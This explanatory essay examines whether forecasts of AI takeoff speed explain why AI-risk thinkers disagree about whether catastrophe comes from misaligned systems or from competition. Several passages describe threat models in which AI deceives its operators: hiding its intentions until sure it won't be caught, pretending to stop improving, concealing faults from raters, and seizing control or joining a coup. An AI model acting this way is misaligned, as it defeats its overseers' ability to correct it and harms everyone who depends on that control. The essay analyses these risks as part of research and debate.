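# Does takeoff speed explain why AI risk thinkers disagree about where catastrophe comes from?

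## What do "takeoff speed" and "where catastrophe lies" mean?

Many researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They disagree about how this would happen. Technical pessimists expect catastrophe to come mainly from AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended. Structural pessimists expect it to come mainly from competition, bad incentives and failed coordination among companies, states and other institutions. They think it could happen even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

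A common explanation for this split is that people disagree about "takeoff", the transition in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. On this account, people who expect the transition to take days or months look for the danger inside the one system that takes off, while people who expect it to take years look for the danger in the society living through it. If that were right, two camps that often misunderstand each other would be arguing about a forecast. But "takeoff speed" and "where catastrophe lies" each have several meanings, and on some of them the explanation is true by definition.

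### Speed, continuity, number of actors and timelines

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which opens by contrasting a breakthrough inside a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. This contrast combines the length of the transition, the smoothness of progress and the number of people involved. People often mix in the date when powerful AI arrives as well. All four can vary independently.

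Strictly, takeoff speed is how long takeoff lasts. Continuity is the absence of large jumps in ability between one generation of systems and the next, and progress without jumps can still be fast. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* gives an example. Suppose that training ever larger models is enough to reach superintelligence. An AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ arithmetic operations to train, and a superintelligent one takes 10³⁴. Ability rises without a jump, but developers need only a little over three times as much computation to get from the first to the second, which might take them a year. If that much computation is still a long way off, takeoff would be smooth and short but would come late.

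Writers easily slip between these senses. For example, *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary written for a student competition, describes a spectrum of views about takeoff *speeds* but defines its two ends by whether progress has sharp discontinuities.

Outsiders most often confuse takeoff speed with how soon AI arrives ("timelines"), hearing "slow takeoff" as "a long time from now". According to the LessWrong post, a slow takeoff may instead mean that AI arrives sooner. If AI gets steadily more useful, people put it to work on AI research early, and each improvement speeds up the next. If AI stays useless for that research until a late breakthrough, the whole process may take longer, even though its last stage is abrupt.

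Takeoff scenarios also differ in the number of leading actors. An outcome is unipolar if one AI system or project gains a decisive lead, and multipolar if many remain comparable in power. The best-known unipolar picture, informally called "FOOM", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field. In it, a single system improves so quickly that the rest of the world can no longer control it. His old opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, expects a takeoff that is very fast but widely distributed. He thinks no project will pull that far ahead, but he also argues that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue that Matthew Barnett compiled in 2020, points out that it is therefore a mistake to call Hanson's view "slow", as people tend to do because he doesn't expect one project to dominate.

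A commenter on Barnett's catalogue distinguishes two kinds of "multipolar" world, one in which many AI systems advance without getting in each other's way and one in which they compete. Only the competitive world gives a structural pessimist much to worry about, and counting the leading projects is not enough to tell the two apart.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI. The loop can start gradually, so the term is not a synonym for fast takeoff. The explainer *What are the differences between a singularity* notes that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but still predicts a slow takeoff.

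### Two ways to measure a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time it takes a machine to go from roughly human level to "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom argued that a takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react and engineers time to test each step, but that nobody outside the project could do much about one lasting hours.

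Both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to observe, and Christiano proposed to watch the economy instead. In his definition, takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. (Someone who thinks output will never double in a single year fits neither description, and Barnett's catalogue adds "no takeoff" for that view.)

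The rule's four-year doubling means that output grows about 19 percent a year, and its one-year doubling means 100 percent. The world economy grows far more slowly. At 3 percent a year it takes about 23 years to double, and Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts the current doubling time at roughly 25 years. Asterisk's debate about explosive growth, *The Great Inflection*, considers a rate close to 19 percent. Ten years of growth at 20 percent would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth century's usual 2 percent.

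The "slow" takeoff Christiano expects is not slow in the everyday sense, and it is faster than what Bostrom calls slow. Christiano expects the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to last years, rather than months or decades, which is roughly a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale. The match is only rough because Bostrom timed ability while Christiano times output, and because Christiano's definition sets a minimum length but no maximum, so a fifty-year run-up would also count as slow. Readers who assume that "slow" in the later debates means decades, as it does for Bostrom, will badly overestimate how much time the "slow" side thinks there is.

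A takeoff can satisfy the rule and look abrupt to the people in it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines an economy in which AI can substitute perfectly for human work and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the arithmetic goes like this:

| Years from parity | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 101 | |
| −3 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
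| −2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| +1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output very nearly doubles over the four years to parity, and a little ordinary growth in the human part completes the doubling. Output then doubles again in one year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet two years before parity, measured growth would have been about 7 percent, a rate some countries have reached without AI. Three years later, the world economy would be four times its original size.

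A fast takeoff by the same definition, in which the economy jumps from business as usual to yearly doublings, would have no precedent in about five thousand years. Daniel Kokotajlo tested a general form of the rule for the research group AI Impacts, asking whether world output had ever doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found one fairly clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a probable earlier one around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Estimates of output that long ago are unreliable, so these exceptions are less certain than the general pattern.

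Despite having done this work, he thinks world output is a poor gauge of takeoff. He argues that the important moment for risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger, and that it need not coincide with a change in growth. AI can speed up an entire economy only once it is cheap enough to replace workers and firms have designed products and built factories around it, which could take years. One very capable system might be enough to gain political or military control, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. He compares this to European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity.

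The measure can also err the other way. In another of his scenarios, a government commandeers a country's large computing centres and gets a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly, but far too expensive to transform the economy. Output then doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's rule even though humanity lost control near the start of it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objects more bluntly that he mainly expects growth of about 5 percent a year until everyone dies.

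These objections seem to show that output is a poor warning sign. But Kokotajlo's proposed replacement makes it harder to test whether takeoff speed explains the split. He would call a takeoff slower the more it has of certain features: small failures that people can learn from, variety among AI systems, widespread alarm about the risk, capabilities distributed over many projects, and a world already in upheaval. A world of many rival projects is a large part of what structural pessimists fear. If "slow" includes it, slow takeoff and structural danger go together by definition.

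Takeoff speed usually refers to both how long the transition takes and how much AI affects the economy beforehand. A fast takeoff takes days to months, with little large-scale impact from AI before it. A slow takeoff takes years, and weaker AI transforms the economy before the strongest systems exist. Textbooks differ in the details. The one from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says a fast takeoff takes days or even hours, and describes a slow one in which output might grow by 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further.

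### Accident, misuse and structure

The main source of the vocabulary for causes of catastrophe is *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They found that analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Fake video made to disrupt an election is misuse, while a self-driving car crashing because it misreads the road is an accident. They objected that both categories look only at the last step in the chain of causes, and they added a structural perspective that looks further back, at how technology shapes people's incentives and how those incentives shape the technology.

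Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent but disputed reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that AI could similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence if better data analysis made it possible to find an enemy's hidden missiles. Each side would then have reason to strike early in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any autonomous weapons.

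They also offer a test, which is to imagine changing one agent. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, the accident or misuse perspective fits. In many situations, however, the risk would stay about the same whoever the agent was. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than who set it off.

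The technical account of AI catastrophe describes a special case of accident, a failure of intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user or operator wants, and the fear is of a system that competently pursues something else. In a misuse account, the AI would obey, and the catastrophe would come from the person using it, such as a terrorist or a dictator. Misuse matters too, but the claim about takeoff speed concerns the other two accounts.

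Real cases do not fit these categories so neatly. Uber's fatal self-driving crash of 2018 was an accident, and commercial pressure was a large part of the reason for it. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, which had at first looked like a failure of machine vision. Engineers had switched that brake off because a car that braked too readily would compare badly with competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

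In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Whittlestone conclude from cases like this that structure is a way of looking at a risk, not a separate category of risk. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the danger from AI is "structural", though one can still ask how much structural causes contribute to a given danger. Their examples include stories of slow takeoff in which competent, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to keep up with rivals. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is known for such stories. A technical pessimist can read them as failures of alignment, and a structural pessimist can read them as failures of coordination.

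Others object to the categories because of what they imply about blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by the machine learning researcher David Krueger, one reader interprets him as saying that much of the danger lies in negligence, which is neither intended nor quite an accident. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replies that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thinks the term "structural" is the one that removes blame, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A developer who releases a dangerous system under competitive pressure could fall into any of these categories, depending on who describes the case.

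### Cause, work and remedy

Much of the apparent disagreement about where catastrophe lies is about what to work on or how to prevent a catastrophe. What someone thinks will cause a catastrophe, what they work on, and what they think would prevent it are separate things, but people often infer one from another.

A person's work is weak evidence of what they think will cause catastrophe, because people choose work partly by what they are good at and what others neglect. Someone who is sure that misaligned goals will be the cause may also believe in civilizational inadequacy, the view that existing institutions are not competent enough to handle a problem of this kind. She may then decide that the technical problem will not be solved in time and campaign for a treaty to halt AI development. She is still a technical pessimist, even though her work and her proposed remedy are political. Similarly,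 a structural pessimist who expects companies to race each other into disaster may do technical work to make alignment methods cheaper, so that companies have less reason to skip them.

A remedy can be a poor guide to the cause of a catastrophe. Nearly any danger from AI would go away if everyone agreed not to build the dangerous thing, so "better coordination would have saved us" is true on almost every account of the cause. The same is true of having more time. The CeSIA textbook recommends slow takeoff because it lets engineers refine their safety measures and gives institutions a chance to coordinate, but that does not show which of the two efforts would fail if a slow takeoff went badly.

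### Three versions of the claim

On the strongest version of the explanation, expecting a fast takeoff is the same belief as expecting one misaligned system to escape control, and expecting a slow takeoff is the same belief as expecting many institutions to mishandle AI. One person who believes, without contradicting herself, that takeoff will last for years and that misaligned goals will kill people would be enough to refute this. So would one who expects a takeoff of weeks and blames the race that led up to it. The only way to protect the claim would be to define "slow" as "with many competing actors", and then it would no longer be about speed.

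A more modest version is statistical. Knowing someone's forecast of takeoff speed may improve the odds of guessing where that person expects catastrophe to come from. Individual exceptions would not refute this, but it would count against the claim if, in a reasonably large group, people's answers to one question did not help predict their answers to the other. The questions have to be separate. A survey option such as "sudden takeover by a single misaligned AI" combines speed with source, so it builds in the correlation. The choice of group also matters, since a dozen prominent writers who have spent years arguing with each other are not a representative sample of AI risk thinkers.

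People who offer this explanation probably mostly mean it as a causal claim, that expecting a fast takeoff leads someone to worry about the technical problem. Even a strong correlation would not establish that, because a person's view of how intelligence works, or a low opinion of governments, could produce both beliefs. The worry might also lead to the expectation, if someone who already pictures a single rogue machine finds a sudden takeoff easier to imagine.

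Better evidence would come from people's cruxes, the beliefs that would change their conclusions if changed. If a technical pessimist imagines a takeoff lasting ten years and still expects catastrophe from misaligned goals, for the same reasons as before, then speed was not her crux. People who have changed their takeoff forecasts are more informative still, because if speed drives their view of where catastrophe comes from, that view should have changed too. But people can be wrong about why they believe things, and someone who revises a takeoff forecast has usually learned other things about AI in the meantime, any of which could have changed their view of the cause.

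## Why would takeoff speed decide where someone expects catastrophe?

*What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (Addison, 2021), a post on an effective altruism forum, describes such a change of mind. JP Addison had believed for years in "fast-takeoff and therefore a unipolar world", where the priorities were to get the leading AI companies to care about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, because there would be only one attempt. Addison then became at least half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and that many systems would compete. Alignment now seemed easier and less likely to be what failed. Addison worried much more about companies cutting safety to keep up with each other, and concluded that "Moloch", a nickname for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value, would contribute more to AI risk than anything else.

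This fits the causal version of the claim well. But Addison changed two beliefs at once, about speed and the number of actors, and the word "therefore" is justified only if the two are linked.

### From a fast takeoff to one system's goals

Suppose several projects are building similar systems and one of them is six months ahead. If takeoff lasts three weeks, the leading system is far beyond human ability before the second project's system has begun to take off. The leader's developers have no chance to learn from slightly weaker versions, and by the time they notice a mistake in the system's goals, they can no longer correct it. Legislatures and regulators need months or years to respond, so they have no influence on the result. Everyone's future depends on one system's goals, and the danger is that its developers got those goals wrong.

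*The polarity problem*, an essay on whether one superintelligence or many would be safer, considers a case where each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. A world with only one then has roughly a 10 percent chance of being safe. In a world with a great many, about 10 percent of them will be aligned, and the essay argues that this would make people more likely to survive. The comparison assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If every company copies the same flawed training method, all their systems may fail together, and having many of them helps little.

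Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, argues for the first step in an early 2026 essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then measures takeoff by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI spends some months improving itself while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop also requires machines to take over the physical side of AI production, so the change takes years and people see signs of it earlier. If the fast view is right, a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons.

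Cotra writes that "this one parameter underlies a huge range of disagreements". Her three examples are whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) could impose its will on all the others, whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct, and whether to slow AI down. These disagreements mostly separate people who are worried about AI from people who are not. Cotra is arguing against sceptics who expect AGI within a few years but think it will make research only modestly faster. Technical and structural pessimists both expect enormous changes, so she can be right about the sceptics without explaining how the two kinds of pessimist differ. The disagreement about a dominant country bears most directly on their dispute, because it is about whether one project could settle the outcome alone.

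The step from a lead in AI to a lead in weapons is a guess, because hardly anyone has estimated how long a huge workforce of advanced AIs would need to develop a particular technology, such as a super bioweapon or self-replicating nanomachines. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, accepts as plausible that automating AI research would quickly produce far better AI. But Epoch AI could think of only one public attempt at this kind of estimate, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could double in size in weeks.

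A short takeoff does not always leave people helpless, either. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* describes a scenario in which developers reach human-level AI by simulating people, who stay loyal to the rest of humanity. The transition from there to superintelligence might take only a few days and could still be controlled, because it would speed up humanity's own thinking. A short takeoff also does not guarantee a single winner, since Hanson expects very fast growth spread over many projects.

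Even if one project wins, the danger may still be that whoever controls an obedient AI will misuse it. Expecting a fast takeoff with one winner is a reason to worry about alignment only for people who already think the winner will probably fail to control its AI.

### From a slow takeoff to competition

In a slow takeoff, companies sell useful AI for years before anyone builds a superintelligent system. They license copies and competitors have time to catch up, which is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then both at Oxford, think a slow takeoff is more likely to end with many actors. Early systems misbehave in ways users can see. Customers do not want products that disobey them, so companies pay people to fix the faults, whether or not the companies care about extinction. By the time AI could threaten everyone, its makers have had years of practice at getting it to do what they want, but no company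 can fix the race between them on its own.

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that takeoff speed changes who does alignment research and what evidence they have. In a fast takeoff, the danger of AI seizing control never looks much more obvious than it does now, so the people already worried about it will do most of the research. They can work as scientists in other fields do, by picking a technical problem and trying to solve it. In a slow takeoff, many of the problems appear first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and industry works on them. Today's worried researchers are then collaborating with a larger number of future ones, who will be in charge of the powerful systems but may not be careful enough or plan far enough ahead. The useful work now is to identify what those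 people will miss, which requires predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when.

Shlegeris's example is a pair of well-known alignment proposals. In "debate", AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, and in "iterated amplification", people use existing AI systems to help train and check the next ones. Shlegeris used to think that only people preoccupied with alignment would have had these ideas. He now expects developers to use simple versions anyway, because once an AI can answer questions, asking it to help judge a new one is an obvious step. On this view, the researchers who proposed these methods were mostly working out how far such methods could go.

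Shlegeris adds that he had trouble communicating with people who expected a slow takeoff, even after they had mostly persuaded him, because he was still implicitly picturing a fast one. He later wrote that the point "continues to explain a lot of disagreements about AI safety". This is good evidence that different assumptions about takeoff speed make people misunderstand each other. But he describes a disagreement about what work to do, and he does not say that competition is what remains once industry has done its part. He fears that the people in charge will be careless about alignment, which is still largely a technical pessimist's worry.

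In the discussion of the post, one commenter doubts that visible failures would make the danger much clearer. Developers often train AI by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which also rewards a system for hiding its faults from them. The commenter compares this to Facebook's newsfeed. When users disliked clickbait, Facebook had a reason to change what the feed optimised for. Echo chambers were harder to notice because each user liked their own feed, but people could see the effect on others, so Facebook came under pressure about those too. The faults that last are those nobody notices or traces back to the feed. A company that fixes problems until it sees no more may end up with a system that only looks aligned.

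Shlegeris replied that people would notice even slight misalignment in products they used all the time, and that small AI catastrophes would make the larger danger more obvious. Someone else objected that the fixes might be useless for later systems. An engineer who gets a self-driving car to behave by adding many special rules has learned little about aligning anything more general.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who answered Addison's question, thinks alignment research is a top priority whether takeoff is fast or slow. A slow takeoff helps only if it gives people enough time to solve the problem and get every developer to adopt the solution, and scientists, standards committees and treaty negotiators can take years or decades to agree. He thinks a hundred years would be enough, and ten might be if someone immediately found a cheap and simple solution. He also thinks it is much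 easier to steer the field away from an unsafe design while it is still theoretical than after someone has published working code.

Byrnes does accept the direction of Addison's argument, that with more than one attempt the technical problem gets easier and many of the problems of competition get harder. He connects the two through the "alignment tax", the extra time and resources needed to make an AI that does a given task safely. If the tax is 1 percent more training time, competing companies may all take it on. If it is a hundred times the computing power and three more years of testing, they probably won't. The danger from competition therefore depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which takeoff speed alone does not determine.

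Mauricio, replying to Addison, asked why companies would ignore safety at all, since they want safe products and talented employees, some of whom care about the risks. Mauricio added that a slow takeoff leaves time for small accidents to frighten the public and bring regulation. Addison had assumed that safe AI would cost perhaps 10 percent more and that a trillion-dollar company would resist the extra cost more than a small laboratory would, but was unsure whether alignment might pay for itself.

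The argument from slow takeoff works only if the profit motive leads companies to align their systems, which solves the technical problem, yet also leads them to neglect safety, which makes their competition dangerous. Both can be true if customers pay for obedient systems and nobody pays to prevent harm that falls on everyone. But customers will not pay to remove a fault they cannot see, so hidden misalignment could survive years of commercial development.

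### Can one project still win a slow takeoff?

The argument also depends on many systems staying comparable for years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that this isn't safe to assume. He granted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still saw a 30 percent or greater chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world if it chose to. He worried more that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might use this advantage than that humans would. He thought a project that had aligned its AI might hold back, and perhaps help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

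He started from the claim that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has been enough to defeat everyone else. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. If progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. Rich backers can support a company for years while it keeps its discoveries secret, and spies do not always close the gap quickly. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

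One commenter objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in the Europe of 1910, and that the United States was defeated politically in Afghanistan despite a lead of very roughly 30 years. Christiano replied that a project that refused to sell its technology would fall behind projects that sold theirs and spent the income on more research. Another commenter pointed out that the 30-year figure came from large countries. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double almost seventeen times to match the whole economy. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés landed in Mexico with an even smaller share of the region's people and income, and ruled it three years later.

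Kokotajlo himself found the mistake he considers most serious. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused the number of secret discoveries a leader holds with the time its rivals would need to catch up. Suppose each project makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader is 300 ahead, a lead of three years. If everyone speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 300 discoveries become a lead of less than four months. The leader would need to be 3,000 discoveries ahead to keep a three-year lead.

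Whether a leading project can gain a decisive advantage depends on where its progress comes from. If every project relies only on its own discoveries, the leader's larger stock helps it make new ones faster, but its lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. At full speed the distance between them has grown, but they are still three seconds apart. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, its rivals get most of the same acceleration and its lead in time shrinks dramatically. He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is distributed, which is nearly the opposite of what he had argued before.

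Slow takeoff is therefore still a fairly good reason to expect many comparable companies. It is a weaker reason to expect comparable states, since Christiano agrees that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In his view, the company would not have to fight the American government if it could take control of the government through lobbying and activism. He usually imagines that the company's own AIs have already taken over the company.

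He also wrote in 2021 that the disaster he found most plausible was one in which many powerful AI systems join together and overthrow human control, as in a coup. Even if takeoff were slow and no single project won, people would still lose control because the systems had the wrong goals.

### Is continuity the real disagreement?

Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, suggests that a person's takeoff forecast and their view about the source of danger may both come from an intuition about whether the world contains true jumps or only steep slopes. People who expect jumps tend to sort AI into weak systems, which can neither kill everyone nor help much with alignment, and strong ones, which could do both. They therefore expect that lessons from the weak systems will not carry over to the strong ones. People who expect slopes think there will also be systems in between, such as ones that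 try to deceive their makers but do it badly. Developers who keep testing for deception during training could catch it at that stage and stop, so they would probably get more than one try. They could also use each system to supervise a slightly smarter one, which, according to *takes on takeoff*, depends on there being no big jump in capabilities.

Kulveit, an alignment researcher, does not think continuity makes AI safe. He can easily imagine people aligning single human-level systems almost perfectly and still ending up powerless, with no idea what is going on in the world. On the continuous view, he writes, some popular stories of misaligned AI become less likely and different ones take their place. This difference in stories is close to the split between technical and structural pessimists, but continuity explains it better than speed does. Kulveit also suspects that the intuition about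 continuity comes more from how people do mathematics than from particular observations. If he is right, persuading a technical pessimist to expect a longer takeoff might not change what that person fears.

Continuity is not much use without time, though. One commenter imagines a new algorithm that trains an AI to a preschooler's level in 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. Kulveit replied that developers with sensible oversight could stop training at roughly human level. Someone else objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving. Even years of practice may not be enough. Christiano, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it.

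### What the two arguments take for granted

Both arguments consider how takeoff speed affects institutions, but institutions may also affect takeoff speed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordination lets the world move through takeoff more slowly. Structural pessimists, who expect governments and companies to fail at coordinating, therefore have a reason to expect a faster takeoff, which is the forecast that the common explanation assigns to their opponents.

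A slow takeoff gives institutions more time, but they may not use it. A danger with a clear threshold can force a decision. Physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before they tested the first bomb, and CERN studied whether its particle collider was safe before turning it on. But in a slow takeoff, each new system may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and every release that goes well makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

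The most secure claim in either argument is that people can learn little from mistakes during a takeoff of days, but a good deal when weaker AI has been in use for years. Getting from there to a source of catastrophe mostly requires assumptions about alignment. The argument from fast takeoff assumes that the leading project will fail to align its system, and the argument from slow takeoff assumes that commercial developers will mostly succeed. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard can agree that a slow takeoff would bring visible failures and many competing companies, and still expect misaligned goals to cause the catastrophe.

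## What did Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about in 2021?

In the autumn of 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, held chatroom conversations about how AI would develop and why it might be dangerous, and published the logs almost unedited. MIRI's index lists sessions with Cotra, Shah, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, and Carl Shulman, who discussed trend extrapolation and AI's economic effects with Yudkowsky. In the best-known sessions, Yudkowsky and Christiano argue about takeoff. If the common explanation were right, Yudkowsky should argue there as a technical pessimist who expects a fast takeoff, and Christiano as a structural pessimist who expects a slow one.

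According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought developers essentially already had the technology for AGI, in systems like OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and only needed to scale it up steadily over the following decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI. He expected the discovery to take people by surprise and lead very quickly to systems that could save or destroy the world.

### A worse version comes first

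Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that is already extremely valuable. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train one that could transform the economy, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. Investors look for such opportunities, so the weaker system should already be changing the world when the stronger one arrives.

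Christiano accepted that progress can be sudden when a large laboratory takes up a problem that only a few hobbyists had worked on. But in his view, once many well-funded teams are competing, they have already found the easy improvements, and a newcomer rarely gets far ahead. He expected AI companies and their suppliers to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI became powerful enough to transform the world.

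Christiano applies the same reasoning to the intelligence explosion. He expects that AI will at some point double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. In *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, the transcript of 14 and 15 September, he estimates that when AI's contribution first matches that of people, its impact will be doubling in about a year, rather than in weeks. The loop can become extremely fast later, but it begins at roughly the pace of the human research it is overtaking. If one system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have escaped control first.

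Christiano leaned toward a slow takeoff but wasn't certain of it. In the comments on "Christiano and Yudkowsky", the last of their transcripts, he gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff by his own economic definition, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined.

### Thresholds, chimpanzees and permits

Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions would come first, but he doubted that they would have much effect. He thinks AI that improves AI may behave like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases others. If each neutron releases 0.999 others on average, the reaction dies away, and if it releases 1.001, the reaction grows. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago, was just short of that threshold an hour before it became self-sustaining. In the same way, a tiny difference in design may separate an AI system whose improvements peter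 out from one whose improvements compound.

Another of his thresholds is the point at which an AI becomes sure it can hide the full meaning of its actions from its operators. If it can hide only 95 percent, it will not try anything, because they would catch it. Once it is sure it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason to wait. A slight improvement in its ability to hide therefore changes its behaviour completely, and until then the operators see a well-behaved system.

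Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. Christiano replied that chimpanzees were not selected for usefulness, and that a trait that isn't under selection can change abruptly while the trait under selection improves smoothly. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful from the start, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

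Yudkowsky answered that the comparison still reveals something about intelligence. Natural selection added fairly few genes to an animal adapted to life as an ape, and its descendants could eventually build nuclear power stations. He concluded that some small change in design must bring a great many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across it too. His argument shows that such a jump is possible, but not that developers will make it before they have built less general systems that transform the economy. He also allowed that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks by many small corrections, might follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did. Christiano's reply is incomplete too, because it explains why the one known case of general intelligence might mislead but not how AI will behave instead.

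In November Yudkowsky argued that companies might invest heavily in profitable special-purpose robots while the line of research that leads to AGI stays small, because early AGI makes a poor robot. He compared them to an investor who wanted fast animals and so put money into improving cheetahs, because humans could not travel faster than a cheetah until very late in their history. Christiano thought the analogy left out the most important step, which is that early AI can speed up the work of the engineers who develop robots and AI. Early humans had no such way to speed up the development of cheetahs. He expected AI to be valuable for automating research years before it could take over the world, so it would attract investment whether or not it was good at operating a robot.

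Yudkowsky also argued that regulation might keep even very capable AI from affecting economic output much. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it, so designing one in an hour would change little. More housing and open borders could make the world much richer, but governments restrict construction and immigration. In one of his examples, a company has the technology for a true self-driving car, but its AI ends the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano replied that AI could still improve many things, including factories, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

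Part of Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about takeoff speed is about how governments will regulate AI. Christiano defines takeoff speed by world output, so someone who expects regulators to keep AI out of the economy will predict a "fast" takeoff even if AI itself improves gradually.

More broadly, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano assumed everybody knows which research will pay off and funds it as soon as they can. He thought AI might develop like that, as computer chips have, but saw no reason to expect it by default. The Wright brothers and the builders of the first atomic pile, for example, worked away from where most of the money was going.

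A reader of the November transcript raised a related problem. Christiano's rule is that crowded fields progress smoothly, but a field can usually be made to look uncrowded by defining it narrowly enough. If a small team had a breakthrough that led to AGI, someone could say afterwards that AI was crowded but the team's particular method was not. Christiano replied that surprises of this size make up only a small share of technological progress. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people notice it and invest in it well before it catches up. This makes the rule easier to test, because outsiders should be able to see the gap between the two methods narrowing.

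### Why they could not find a test

Christiano offered to let Yudkowsky choose any question in AI, science or technology for them to bet on. They spent hours looking and found very little to bet on.

The disagreement was hard to settle partly because Yudkowsky and Christiano both predicted the next few years by extending present trends, so their stories look much alike until near the end. Yudkowsky described his own as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that continues until it ends the world smoothly.

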